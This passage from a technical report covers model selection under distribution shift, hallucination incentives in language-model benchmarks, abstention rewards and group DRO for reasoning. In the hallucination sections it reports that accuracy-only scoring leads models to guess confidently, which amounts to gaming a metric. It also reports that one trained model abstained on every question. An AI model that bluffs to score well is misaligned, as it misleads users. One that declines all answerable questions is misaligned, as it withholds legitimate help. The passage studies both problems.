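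Training with a weighted sum of losses has the same limitation. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives a theorem that each point of the front can be reached with some weighting if the set of achievable results, extended to include all worse results, is convex. Convex losses over a convex set of models would be enough, but neural networks don't meet these conditions.

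*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes an alternative, Chebyshev scalarisation, that can reach the whole front. It multiplies the shortfall on each goal by a weight and minimises the largest result. With a target of 100% for both goals, and weights of 0.75 on the average and 0.25 on the worst group, the largest weighted shortfall is 20 for A, 5.25 for B and 5.03 for C, so C is best by this measure.

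The missing models do not always matter. On a bias-mitigation task, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found that a weighted sum produced a similar front to a method without this limitation, although the weighted sum needed more trial weights. Choosing those weights is also difficult. In the example above, steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1 would select A once and B ten times. The number of combinations also grows quickly as goals are added, from 11 for two goals to 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

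### Model selection as part of the objective

Every selection rule scores models on some set of validation data and assumes something about how the new data will relate to the old. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing a model's settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting its parameters, and that a training method without a selection rule is incomplete.

Pooling validation data from all the training environments assumes that the new environment will resemble them. Holding out each training environment in turn assumes only that the training and new environments come from the same wider population, but it requires a separate training run for each held-out environment. On Colored MNIST, switching from pooled to held-out validation lowered ERM's average accuracy from 52.0% to 34.2%.

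Hanselle and colleagues measured the effect of the selection rule in experiments from May 2026. They trained a ResNet-18 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 19 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Besides ERM, they tried five methods:

- vicinal risk minimisation, which adds random noise to the inputs
- Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels
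- Wasserstein DRO
- the exponential tilt on individual losses
- label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to the others

They also trained every combination of these methods, and gave each combination the same number of trial settings.

When settings were tuned on clean images, Wasserstein DRO had the lowest error on corrupted images (19.5%, against 25.1% for ERM). But a developer who also used clean images to choose between the methods would not reliably have picked it. The table gives the error in per cent after choosing both the method and its settings.

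| Validation data | Single methods only | Combinations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 24.4 | 24.0 |
| The other three corruption groups | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| The corruption group being tested | 14.0 | 12.2 |

Choosing on images with other kinds of corruption removed about three-quarters of the difference between choosing on clean images and choosing on the corruption being tested. It also made combinations worthwhile, since they then reduced the error by 1.9 points, compared with 0.4 points when the researchers chose on clean images.

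Clean images were a poor guide because strong settings of every method tended to hurt performance on them more than they helped. In one comparison, the tilt alone had a lower loss on clean validation images than the combination of Mixup, Wasserstein DRO and label smoothing (0.179 against 0.192), but a higher error on corrupted images (24.7% against 15.7%). Adding a fourth or fifth method to that combination brought no further improvement.

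The benefit of choosing on other corruptions was also uneven. The next table gives the percentage error for combinations, averaged over the three repetitions.

| Corruption group tested | Chosen on clean images | Chosen on the other groups | Chosen on the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| Blur | 23.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Weather | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Digital | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

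Noise accounts for more than 60% of the average improvement over using clean images. For weather and digital effects, using the other corruptions gave slightly worse results than using clean images in one of the three repetitions. All four groups are artificial changes to the same photographs, so a developer should not expect blurred images to be as good a guide to a new hospital or country as they are to other corruptions.

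Mild corruptions were a useful guide to severe ones. When the researchers chose models using the mildest version of every corruption and tested them on the harshest, the average error was 27.5%. It was 41.8% when they chose using clean images and 25.4% when they chose using the harshest version itself.

### A reward model tested on a different kind of question

Hanselle and colleagues ran a second experiment on reward models, which score a language model's answers to help train it. They trained on 30,331 pairs of answers in which people had chosen the more helpful one, and tested on pairs in which people had chosen the more harmless one. The reward model makes an error when it gives the rejected answer the higher score, so guessing has an error rate of 50%.

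Choosing a single method on held-out helpfulness pairs gave an error of 48.0%, barely better than guessing, and allowing combinations of methods reduced it only to 47.4%. Choosing on harmlessness pairs gave an error of 38.6% with a single method and 32.1% when combinations were allowed.

The helpfulness data were almost useless for making the choice, because no method at any strength improved the validation loss over ERM by more than 0.0001. Yet adding random noise to the inputs, with its strength tuned on those same data, gave an error of 38.8% on harmlessness. A developer who had chosen that method in advance would have done almost as well as one who used harmlessness labels to choose a single method.

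The gain from choosing on harmlessness pairs is an optimistic estimate of the gain under an unfamiliar shift, because the researchers chose on one half of the harmlessness data, reported results on the other half, and had no third kind of question to test on. The fixed network that turned each conversation into numbers had also been trained on this collection of preferences, so the distribution was new only to the small scoring network on top of it.

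### Different metrics select different methods

The best method also depended on the metric. Hanselle and colleagues tuned on the corruption being tested, separately for each metric. Wasserstein DRO had an error of 14.2%, compared with 21.8% for Mixup, but Mixup was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 4.6 percentage points compared with 7.3. On the reward-model task, with tuning on helpfulness pairs, adding noise gave the lowest error and Mixup gave the best calibration.

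Averages over corruptions can hide similar conflicts. Wasserstein DRO reduced the error on 15 of the 19 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on images with altered contrast and by 2.6 points on foggy ones. Someone building a camera for foggy roads might therefore reject the method with the best average.

Training length can also affect the choice. In a pilot study where a quarter of the labels were wrong, Mixup's advantage over ERM was 7.2 points after 180 passes through the data, but only 1.9 points when the researchers chose the best stopping time for each run. Most of the apparent gain came from training ERM for too long. Stopping all the runs very early would have distorted the comparison in the other direction, because the ranking of settings after 20 passes was almost the reverse of the ranking after 180.

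### Tuning on the shift that one reports

A developer who tunes on one shift and reports results on the same shift will usually overstate how well the model handles others. In the noise experiment above, that developer would have reported an error of 14.0%, while one who had not seen noisy images in advance got 21.5%. Using separate images for tuning and reporting, as Hanselle and colleagues did, does not solve this. It keeps the developer from choosing a model that was merely lucky on certain images, but the settings are still tailored to noise.

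Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call choosing a model by its performance on the test environment an oracle, and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They ask researchers who report such results to label them clearly and to limit how often they query the test environment. In their own experiments, they allowed 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings, and did not use the test environment to decide when to stop training.

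Popular benchmarks can make this mistake easy. The Waterbirds validation set has the same distribution as its test set, so Hanselle and colleagues treat model selection on it as an oracle and also report each model's results at the end of a fixed training run. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) is stricter. It tunes every method only on data from the original setting, as a developer must before deployment, and then checks whether the gains last as the shift grows.

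### When no shifted validation data exist

Average accuracy is a bad substitute for worst-group accuracy when the validation data contain the groups of interest but the groups are unlabelled. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that tuning by average accuracy sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, even for methods designed to train without group labels.

*Change is Hard* tested choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class, an alternative that needs no group labels. This was the best such criterion on 10 of 12 datasets, and the chosen models' worst-group accuracy was an average of 2.4% lower than with oracle selection. Worst-class accuracy makes a failing group easier to see, but the group can still go unnoticed. With the Waterbirds training mix, for example, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and still classify 95.0% of all waterbirds correctly.

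A developer with unlabelled inputs from the new setting can reweight the old validation data to resemble them, using the same probability ratio that corrects for covariate shift in training. *SIMSHIFT* (2025) estimates a model's error in the new setting this way. The method assumes that the right label for a given input stays the same, so it would fail on Colored MNIST. Large weights also make the estimate noisier. After reweighting from a 95/5 mix to a 50/50 mix, 1,000 validation examples provide about as much information as 190 equally weighted examples.

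Medical records often have missing outcomes as well. A hospital may know a test result only for the patients whose doctors ordered the test, and those patients differ from the rest. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a method for estimating a model's error in a new setting. The method corrects for both the change in patients and the missing outcomes, provided the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing. In experiments on intensive-care records, its estimates tracked the true error more closely than those from methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

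Properties of the trained network are a less reliable guide. Researchers have long linked flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, to good performance on new data. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use measures related to flatness to choose the best of 48 networks on several biological tasks. They first calculated the rank correlation between the networks' validation loss and their loss under the shift. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks involving drug molecules, so ordinary validation data were still useful for those tasks. On two protein tasks it was 0.01 and −0.10.

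The new measure did not solve the problem on those protein tasks. On one, it selected a network with lower error than validation did in all 20 repetitions, but 99.8% of the units in its typical choice were inactive, and that network made almost the same prediction for every protein. On the other, combining the measure with validation loss made the choice significantly worse. Every protein in the shifted data was fitter than any in training, and the best network for them was four times as wide as the one validation selected.

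Labelling a few examples from the new setting is often the best way to choose a model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) concludes that validation data from another distribution can't in general identify the best model reliably, and develops a method for deciding which new examples to label. Labels are most useful where the candidate models disagree.

### Reporting rules for medical devices

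The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued nonbinding draft guidance in January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. A summary by the law firm Fenwick, *FDA requests public comment on how to measure and manage performance*, lists sensitivity, specificity and the AUC among the expected measures, along with repeatability studies and separate results for subgroups.

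Blue Goat Cyber, a medical-device security company, advises manufacturers to document how they chose their settings and how they kept the training, validation and test data independent. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals and breaking down results by age, sex, type of device, site and, where clinically relevant, race or ethnicity.

Such a report would show a regulator much more than an average, but the standard subgroups might not include the one on which the model fails. The pneumothorax detector did badly on patients without a chest drain, but its results by age, sex and hospital could have looked acceptable. To catch this failure, a manufacturer would have to label the images by whether the patient had a drain, and set a minimum accuracy for patients without one before choosing a model.

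## Language models: guessing, abstaining and hard cases

A language model can reply that it doesn't know the answer, an option that the classifiers in earlier sections lacked. Most tests of language models give that reply the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

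### Facts that appear only once

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Researchers call the result a base model. A base model rarely makes spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one to predict it reliably. A birthday that appears only once in the text, perhaps in an obituary, is at the edge of the training distribution.

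The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often the model will lack an answer. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthday is missing from the training text, according to an estimator that Alan Turing devised. The base model has learned that such statements contain a date, so it produces one, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals all appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

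If *s* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, the bound is roughly

$$\text{error rate} \;\gtrsim\; s - \delta$$

when the training set is large and each question has many possible wrong answers. The term δ is needed because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. To find δ, take every response to which the model gives more than a certain probability. δ is the gap between the total probability of those responses under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. If the text usually gives an answer, a model that always abstains has a large δ. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would otherwise lower its cross-entropy loss.

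The proof uses the base model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above the cut-off. Half the test statements are valid and half are random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus δ and minus the ratio of valid to wrong responses. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and an abstention, so the ratio is about 0.5%. A model that misclassifies 10% of the test statements therefore errs in at least 19.5% of its own responses, minus δ. They also describe a calibrated model with an error rate of about *s*, so the lower bound for one-off facts can't be raised much.

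The bound assumes that facts are random and independent, and it covers only one cause of error. Models have often invented references, even though most book and article titles appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model could be the cause in such cases. For example, older language models predicted each word from only the previous two, so they could not reliably predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of". On an equal mix of such sentences, they had to be wrong at least half the time.

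Even so, hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product, because developers train the base model further and can teach it to abstain when it lacks an answer.

### Why guessing raises accuracy

On most benchmarks, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares a hypothetical model that always admits when it is unsure with a similar one that guesses instead. The model that guesses scores higher, although it is less trustworthy.

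Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, and only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. But under its scoring instructions, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 points out of 10 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

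| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Across all questions, the older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes nearly three times as many errors. A developer who selected by accuracy would keep o4-mini, even though it was right on about 24% of the questions it answered, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

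### Setting a penalty for errors

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, a right answer still earns 1 and an abstention still earns 0. Answering then earns an average of

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is greater than zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). A developer who wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t* should therefore set

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are worth the same. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for a threshold of 90%.

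Giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. With *t* = 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

On OpenAI's figures, o4-mini keeps its lead over gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 3, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −201, both worse than the zero they would have scored by abstaining on every question.

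Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its index runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for refusing to answer. According to Artificial Analysis, an index of 0 means that a model gave as many correct answers as incorrect ones. This scoring corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

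In results from April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the benchmark, at 57%. With that accuracy, a model's index could be anywhere from 14, if it answered all the other questions wrongly, to 57, if it declined them all. Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. By June, Artificial Analysis listed a lowest rate of 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This model is very small and unlikely to answer more questions correctly than larger models, so it probably declined most of the questions it could not answer. A low hallucination rate alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a model. The benchmark has since moved to version 1.1, for which Artificial Analysis reports a net score.

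### Stating the penalty in the question

Teachers have long penalised wrong answers in exams, and students know the rule before they decide whether to guess. Benchmarks that penalise errors have usually applied the penalty only when scoring, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. They also want developers to convert existing benchmarks to this form, because separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

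They repeated the SimpleQA comparison with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without a stated scoring rule, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions and o4-mini on 20.6%. When the prompt stated that there was no penalty and that the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini's was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it newly attempted, compared with 43% of those it had already answered, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

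The researchers then tested whether open rubrics would favour a simple way of reducing hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives results for four models in February 2026. The first four columns show percentages of all questions when the prompt stated no rule, and the errors are calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show the average score when the prompt stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

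| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. With the rule stated, the check raised every model's score. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they answered too often even when the rule was stated.

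Stating that there was no penalty raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, but GPT-5's only from 49% to 50%. Much of the original gap between them therefore came from how often they abstained.

The researchers also report that the check raised accuracy by one or two points when there was no penalty. But they used a different check there, which chose the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the result doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy. The experiment also doesn't establish that stating the rule was necessary for the check to look worthwhile when errors lose a point, because scoring the ordinary answers with that penalty would also have favoured the check.

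### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Ordinary prompts are therefore closer to real use than open rubrics. A model could learn to abstain whenever a prompt mentions a penalty but keep guessing in everyday conversation.

The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry, and using one threshold for a whole benchmark ignores that difference. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess".

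*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) adds that a penalty for wrong answers gives a model an incentive to abstain when unsure but doesn't ensure that its confidence is accurate. A model with 90% confidence on questions it gets right half the time will answer them under a penalty of 3 and lose an average of one point per question.

The argument about incentives also does not fully support its conclusion about developers. The four-model experiment shows that different scoring would favour a method that reduces errors, but it does not show that developers would change their models in response.

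### Rewarding abstention in training

A developer can also put the penalty into the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the program can check an answer directly, the developer doesn't need a reward model. A reward model may fail on a new kind of question, as in the harmlessness experiment in the previous section.

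In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a chosen value *r* for "I don't know". If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four possible answers plus "I don't know". The table gives the results in per cent.

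| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no option to abstain | – | 46.8 | 53.2 | – | 67.5 | 32.5 | – |
| Untrained, option to abstain | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
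| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

At *r* = −0.5, even a blind guess among four answers is worth as much as an abstention, and neither model abstained. At *r* = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and earned 0.3 per question, whereas answering everything at its original accuracy would have earned about −0.06. Abstaining every time was therefore a safe choice, although a model that could identify the questions it knew would have earned more. A reward that suits one model can thus make a weaker model useless by leading it to answer nothing.

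For Qwen, the same reward cut errors from 27.3% to 10.3%, but also cut right answers from 65.4% to 48.0%. The trained model scores higher than the untrained one only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.02 points. With a penalty of 3, it scores 17 per 100 questions, compared with −17 for the untrained model. The held-out test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

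On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, Granite almost never abstained, even when the prompt allowed it. After reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.25, it still never abstained. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces, so Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite on medical questions, after replacing a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with *r* = −0.5, this model answered 35% of the mathematics problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. Before any of this training, with the option to abstain, Granite had answered 46% correctly and 54% incorrectly.

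Choosing the "I don't know" examples more carefully gave worse results. The researchers assigned that answer to the questions Granite had originally got wrong, and the model then abstained about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning, it got 21.3% of the problems right and 33.7% wrong, and abstained on 44.4%. At *r* = 0, this version abstained on 96.1% of the problems.

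### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with filtering the unmodified model's answers. Their scoring rule depends on a threshold τ given in the prompt. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. At τ = 0.75, these scores are a quarter of the rewards 1, −3 and 0, so the incentive is the same as the one derived above.

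In an earlier phase of their work, they tested the claim about accuracy-only scoring. They trained some copies of Qwen3-14B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and others with a penalty that depended on the threshold. When they scored both groups with the penalty, the copies trained without it averaged 0.17 points less per question on TriviaQA and 0.31 less on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

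In the main study, a confidence filter prompted the original model to judge whether its own answer was true, converted the result into a probability and released the answer only if the probability exceeded τ. The learned selector did the same with a copy of the model trained on 8,000 question–answer pairs to recognise correct answers. The researchers trained and calibrated both on TriviaQA. The table averages results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning.

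| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong when answering | NQ-Open score | Answered | Wrong when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.1412 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.2786 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.0091 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.0225 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Confidence filter | 0.0242 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.0308 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.0425 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.0120 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
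| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and was wrong less often when it answered. It scored 0.018 higher, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.026. The reinforcement learning variants all scored higher on average than the untrained model, but the planned comparisons between variants were inconclusive. For instance, making the penalty depend on the stated threshold raised the score by 0.036 compared with a fixed penalty, but the interval included zero (−0.022 to 0.084).

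Part of the difficulty is that this kind of training compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right three times. A right answer's reward is then 0.71 higher than the average of the other seven, whether τ is 0.65 or 0.85, because changing τ raises or lowers all eight rewards equally. The penalty for an error affects the update only if at least one of the eight responses is an abstention. More training on questions that the model always tries to answer would therefore not teach it to take the penalty into account.

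On NQ-Open, no method did better than abstaining on every question. The filter released only answers that it rated at least 65% or 85% likely to be right, but the grading program marked 64% of them wrong. The change of dataset had made the filter's probabilities unreliable, as changes of camera had made the retinal networks' probabilities unreliable.

Strict grading also explains some of these errors. The program accepted only answers that matched a listed form. A human review of 150 responses, with suggested labels from ChatGPT, found 40 that the program had wrongly rejected. Correcting the grades of the reviewed responses barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's score to −0.004, with an interval that included zero.

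### Group DRO for reasoning problems

Abstention helps little when a developer wants the model to solve its hardest problems. The developer can instead devote more of the training to those problems. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* by grouping problems of similar difficulty.

The baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models on mathematics. It draws problems uniformly, and the model attempts each the same number of times, four in these experiments. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one attempt is right (+1) and three are wrong (−1), the right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes attempts with positive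 advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The method groups problems without manual labels. It tracks how often the model has recently solved each problem within eight attempts and sorts the problems into bands by that rate. As the model improves, a problem changes bands only after its rate crosses the boundary by a set margin, so that random variation doesn't keep moving it back and forth.

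The first version, Prompt-GDRO, multiplies the advantages in each band by a weight that grows exponentially with the band's average loss, much as the group DRO algorithm does for fixed groups. It uses a running average of the loss per problem, so a band doesn't get a high weight just because it contains many problems.

Early in training, the extra weight went mostly to problems that the model could sometimes solve, even though many others remained unsolved. This makes sense under GRPO, because if all four attempts at a problem fail, they have the same reward and every advantage is zero, so a larger weight changes nothing. Group DRO's weights similarly had almost no effect on images that a network had memorised, but there the loss was near zero because the network already classified the images correctly.

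The second version, Rollout-GDRO, changes the number of attempts per problem instead of the weights. The average stays at four, but problems with more variable results get more. The noise in the training updates is lowest when the number of attempts is proportional to the square root of a band's variance. Suppose half of the problems have a variance of 1 and half have a variance of 9. The best allocation is two attempts for each problem in the first half and six for each in the second. Dividing each variance by the number of attempts gives an average of 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 9/6 = 1.0, compared with 1.25 if every problem gets four attempts.

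Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts, across several benchmarks.

| Model | Uniform training | Extra weight | Extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

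The gains are between 5 and 7 percentage points, or about 10% of the baseline on average. Average accuracy over single attempts also rose for every model and benchmark, though sometimes by very little. On MATH 500, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 63.2% with extra weight, and the largest model's rose from 73.5% to 76.2%. In these experiments, performance on hard problems improved without lowering the average, unlike in the image experiments, where gains for small groups often lowered it.

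Most of these figures are averages, so they don't show how the worst group fared. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with uniform training, 37.7% with group DRO on fixed classes and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

The main results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high. Tracking the groups also takes extra computing time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, calculating advantages took 0.04 seconds per training step with GRPO, 0.36 with extra weight and 0.45 with extra attempts. Panaganti and colleagues did not test the models systematically under distribution shift, and they say the method might overfit to peculiarities of the training set. Grouping problems by difficulty protects against a change in the proportion of hard problems of a familiar kind, which is a narrower goal than handling unfamiliar problems.

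### Variables that the model cannot observe

Difficulty can be estimated from the model's attempts, but some causes of a shift do not appear in the data the model receives. Prompts differ between places and periods, as the WildChat study found, but the text may not reveal the writer's age, purpose or knowledge. Other details are in the text but are lost when a model converts the text into numbers. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derive a limit on how much harm these omitted variables could do.

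They start from a developer with labelled text from one source and unlabelled text from the place where the model will be used. The usual correction gives each training example the probability ratio from the first section. A "doubly robust" estimate adds a second model that predicts the loss, and it is accurate if either the ratio or the second model is right. Both can be wrong if they depend on a variable that the developer has not observed. Lin and colleagues therefore add a margin to the estimate:

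$$\text{worst-case loss} = L_{\text{DR}} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

*L*<sub>DR</sub> is the doubly robust estimate. σ measures how much of the loss the second model fails to predict, and ν measures the size of the ratios. The developer can calculate both from the data, but has to assume values for the other three quantities, which describe the missing variable. *C<sub>Y</sub>* measures how much that variable would improve the prediction of the loss, *C<sub>D</sub>* measures how much it would change the ratios, and ρ measures how closely those two effects coincide.

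Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on text by older writers and 0.6 on text by younger ones, and that nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. Older writers supply 75% of the training data but only 25% of the text in use. Because the training data and the text in use look the same, every ratio in the usual correction is 1. The estimated loss is therefore 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30, while the true loss in use is 0.50.

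In this example σ is 0.173 and ν is 1. Age explains all the remaining variation in the loss, so *C<sub>Y</sub>* is 1. The correct ratios would be 1/3 for older writers and 3 for younger ones, which makes *C<sub>D</sub>* 1.155. The ratio is highest where the loss is highest, so ρ is 1. The margin is 1.155 × 0.173 = 0.20, which equals the missing amount. A developer who assumed a weaker hidden variable would still underestimate the loss, and one who assumed a stronger variable would overestimate it.

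Lin and colleagues tested the bound on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems from MATH and altered versions from MATH-Perturb. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the reasoning needed. The usual correction underestimated the loss on both kinds of altered problem, and by more on the second. The worst-case bound matched the true loss at some assumed strength of the missing variables. However, the researchers used the altered problems' labels to find that strength, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer without those labels would have chosen it.

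The bound can also serve as a training objective, because minimising it favours models whose performance depends less on what is missing. The researchers first tried this on Amazon product reviews with artificial labels. They knew all ten features behind each label and hid some of them. Training on the bound gave better results on the new type of product than training on the doubly robust estimate, and the advantage grew with the strength of the hidden features. The models were simple linear ones based on counts of word categories, so the results provide little evidence about training a large language model this way.

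On real data, the researchers did not know the correct strength. They tried 11 values on each of two tasks. In both, the improvement over the doubly robust model peaked and then declined as the assumption became more pessimistic. The best value was around 0.8 on EmoBank, where the task is to rate how positive a sentence sounds and the source and target differed in the feeling the writer intended. It was around 0.06 for detecting hate speech, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from Gab, another social media site.

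A developer without target labels can set a plausible value by hiding some of the available features and measuring how much the estimates change. This assumes that the unobserved variables are about as influential as the hidden features.
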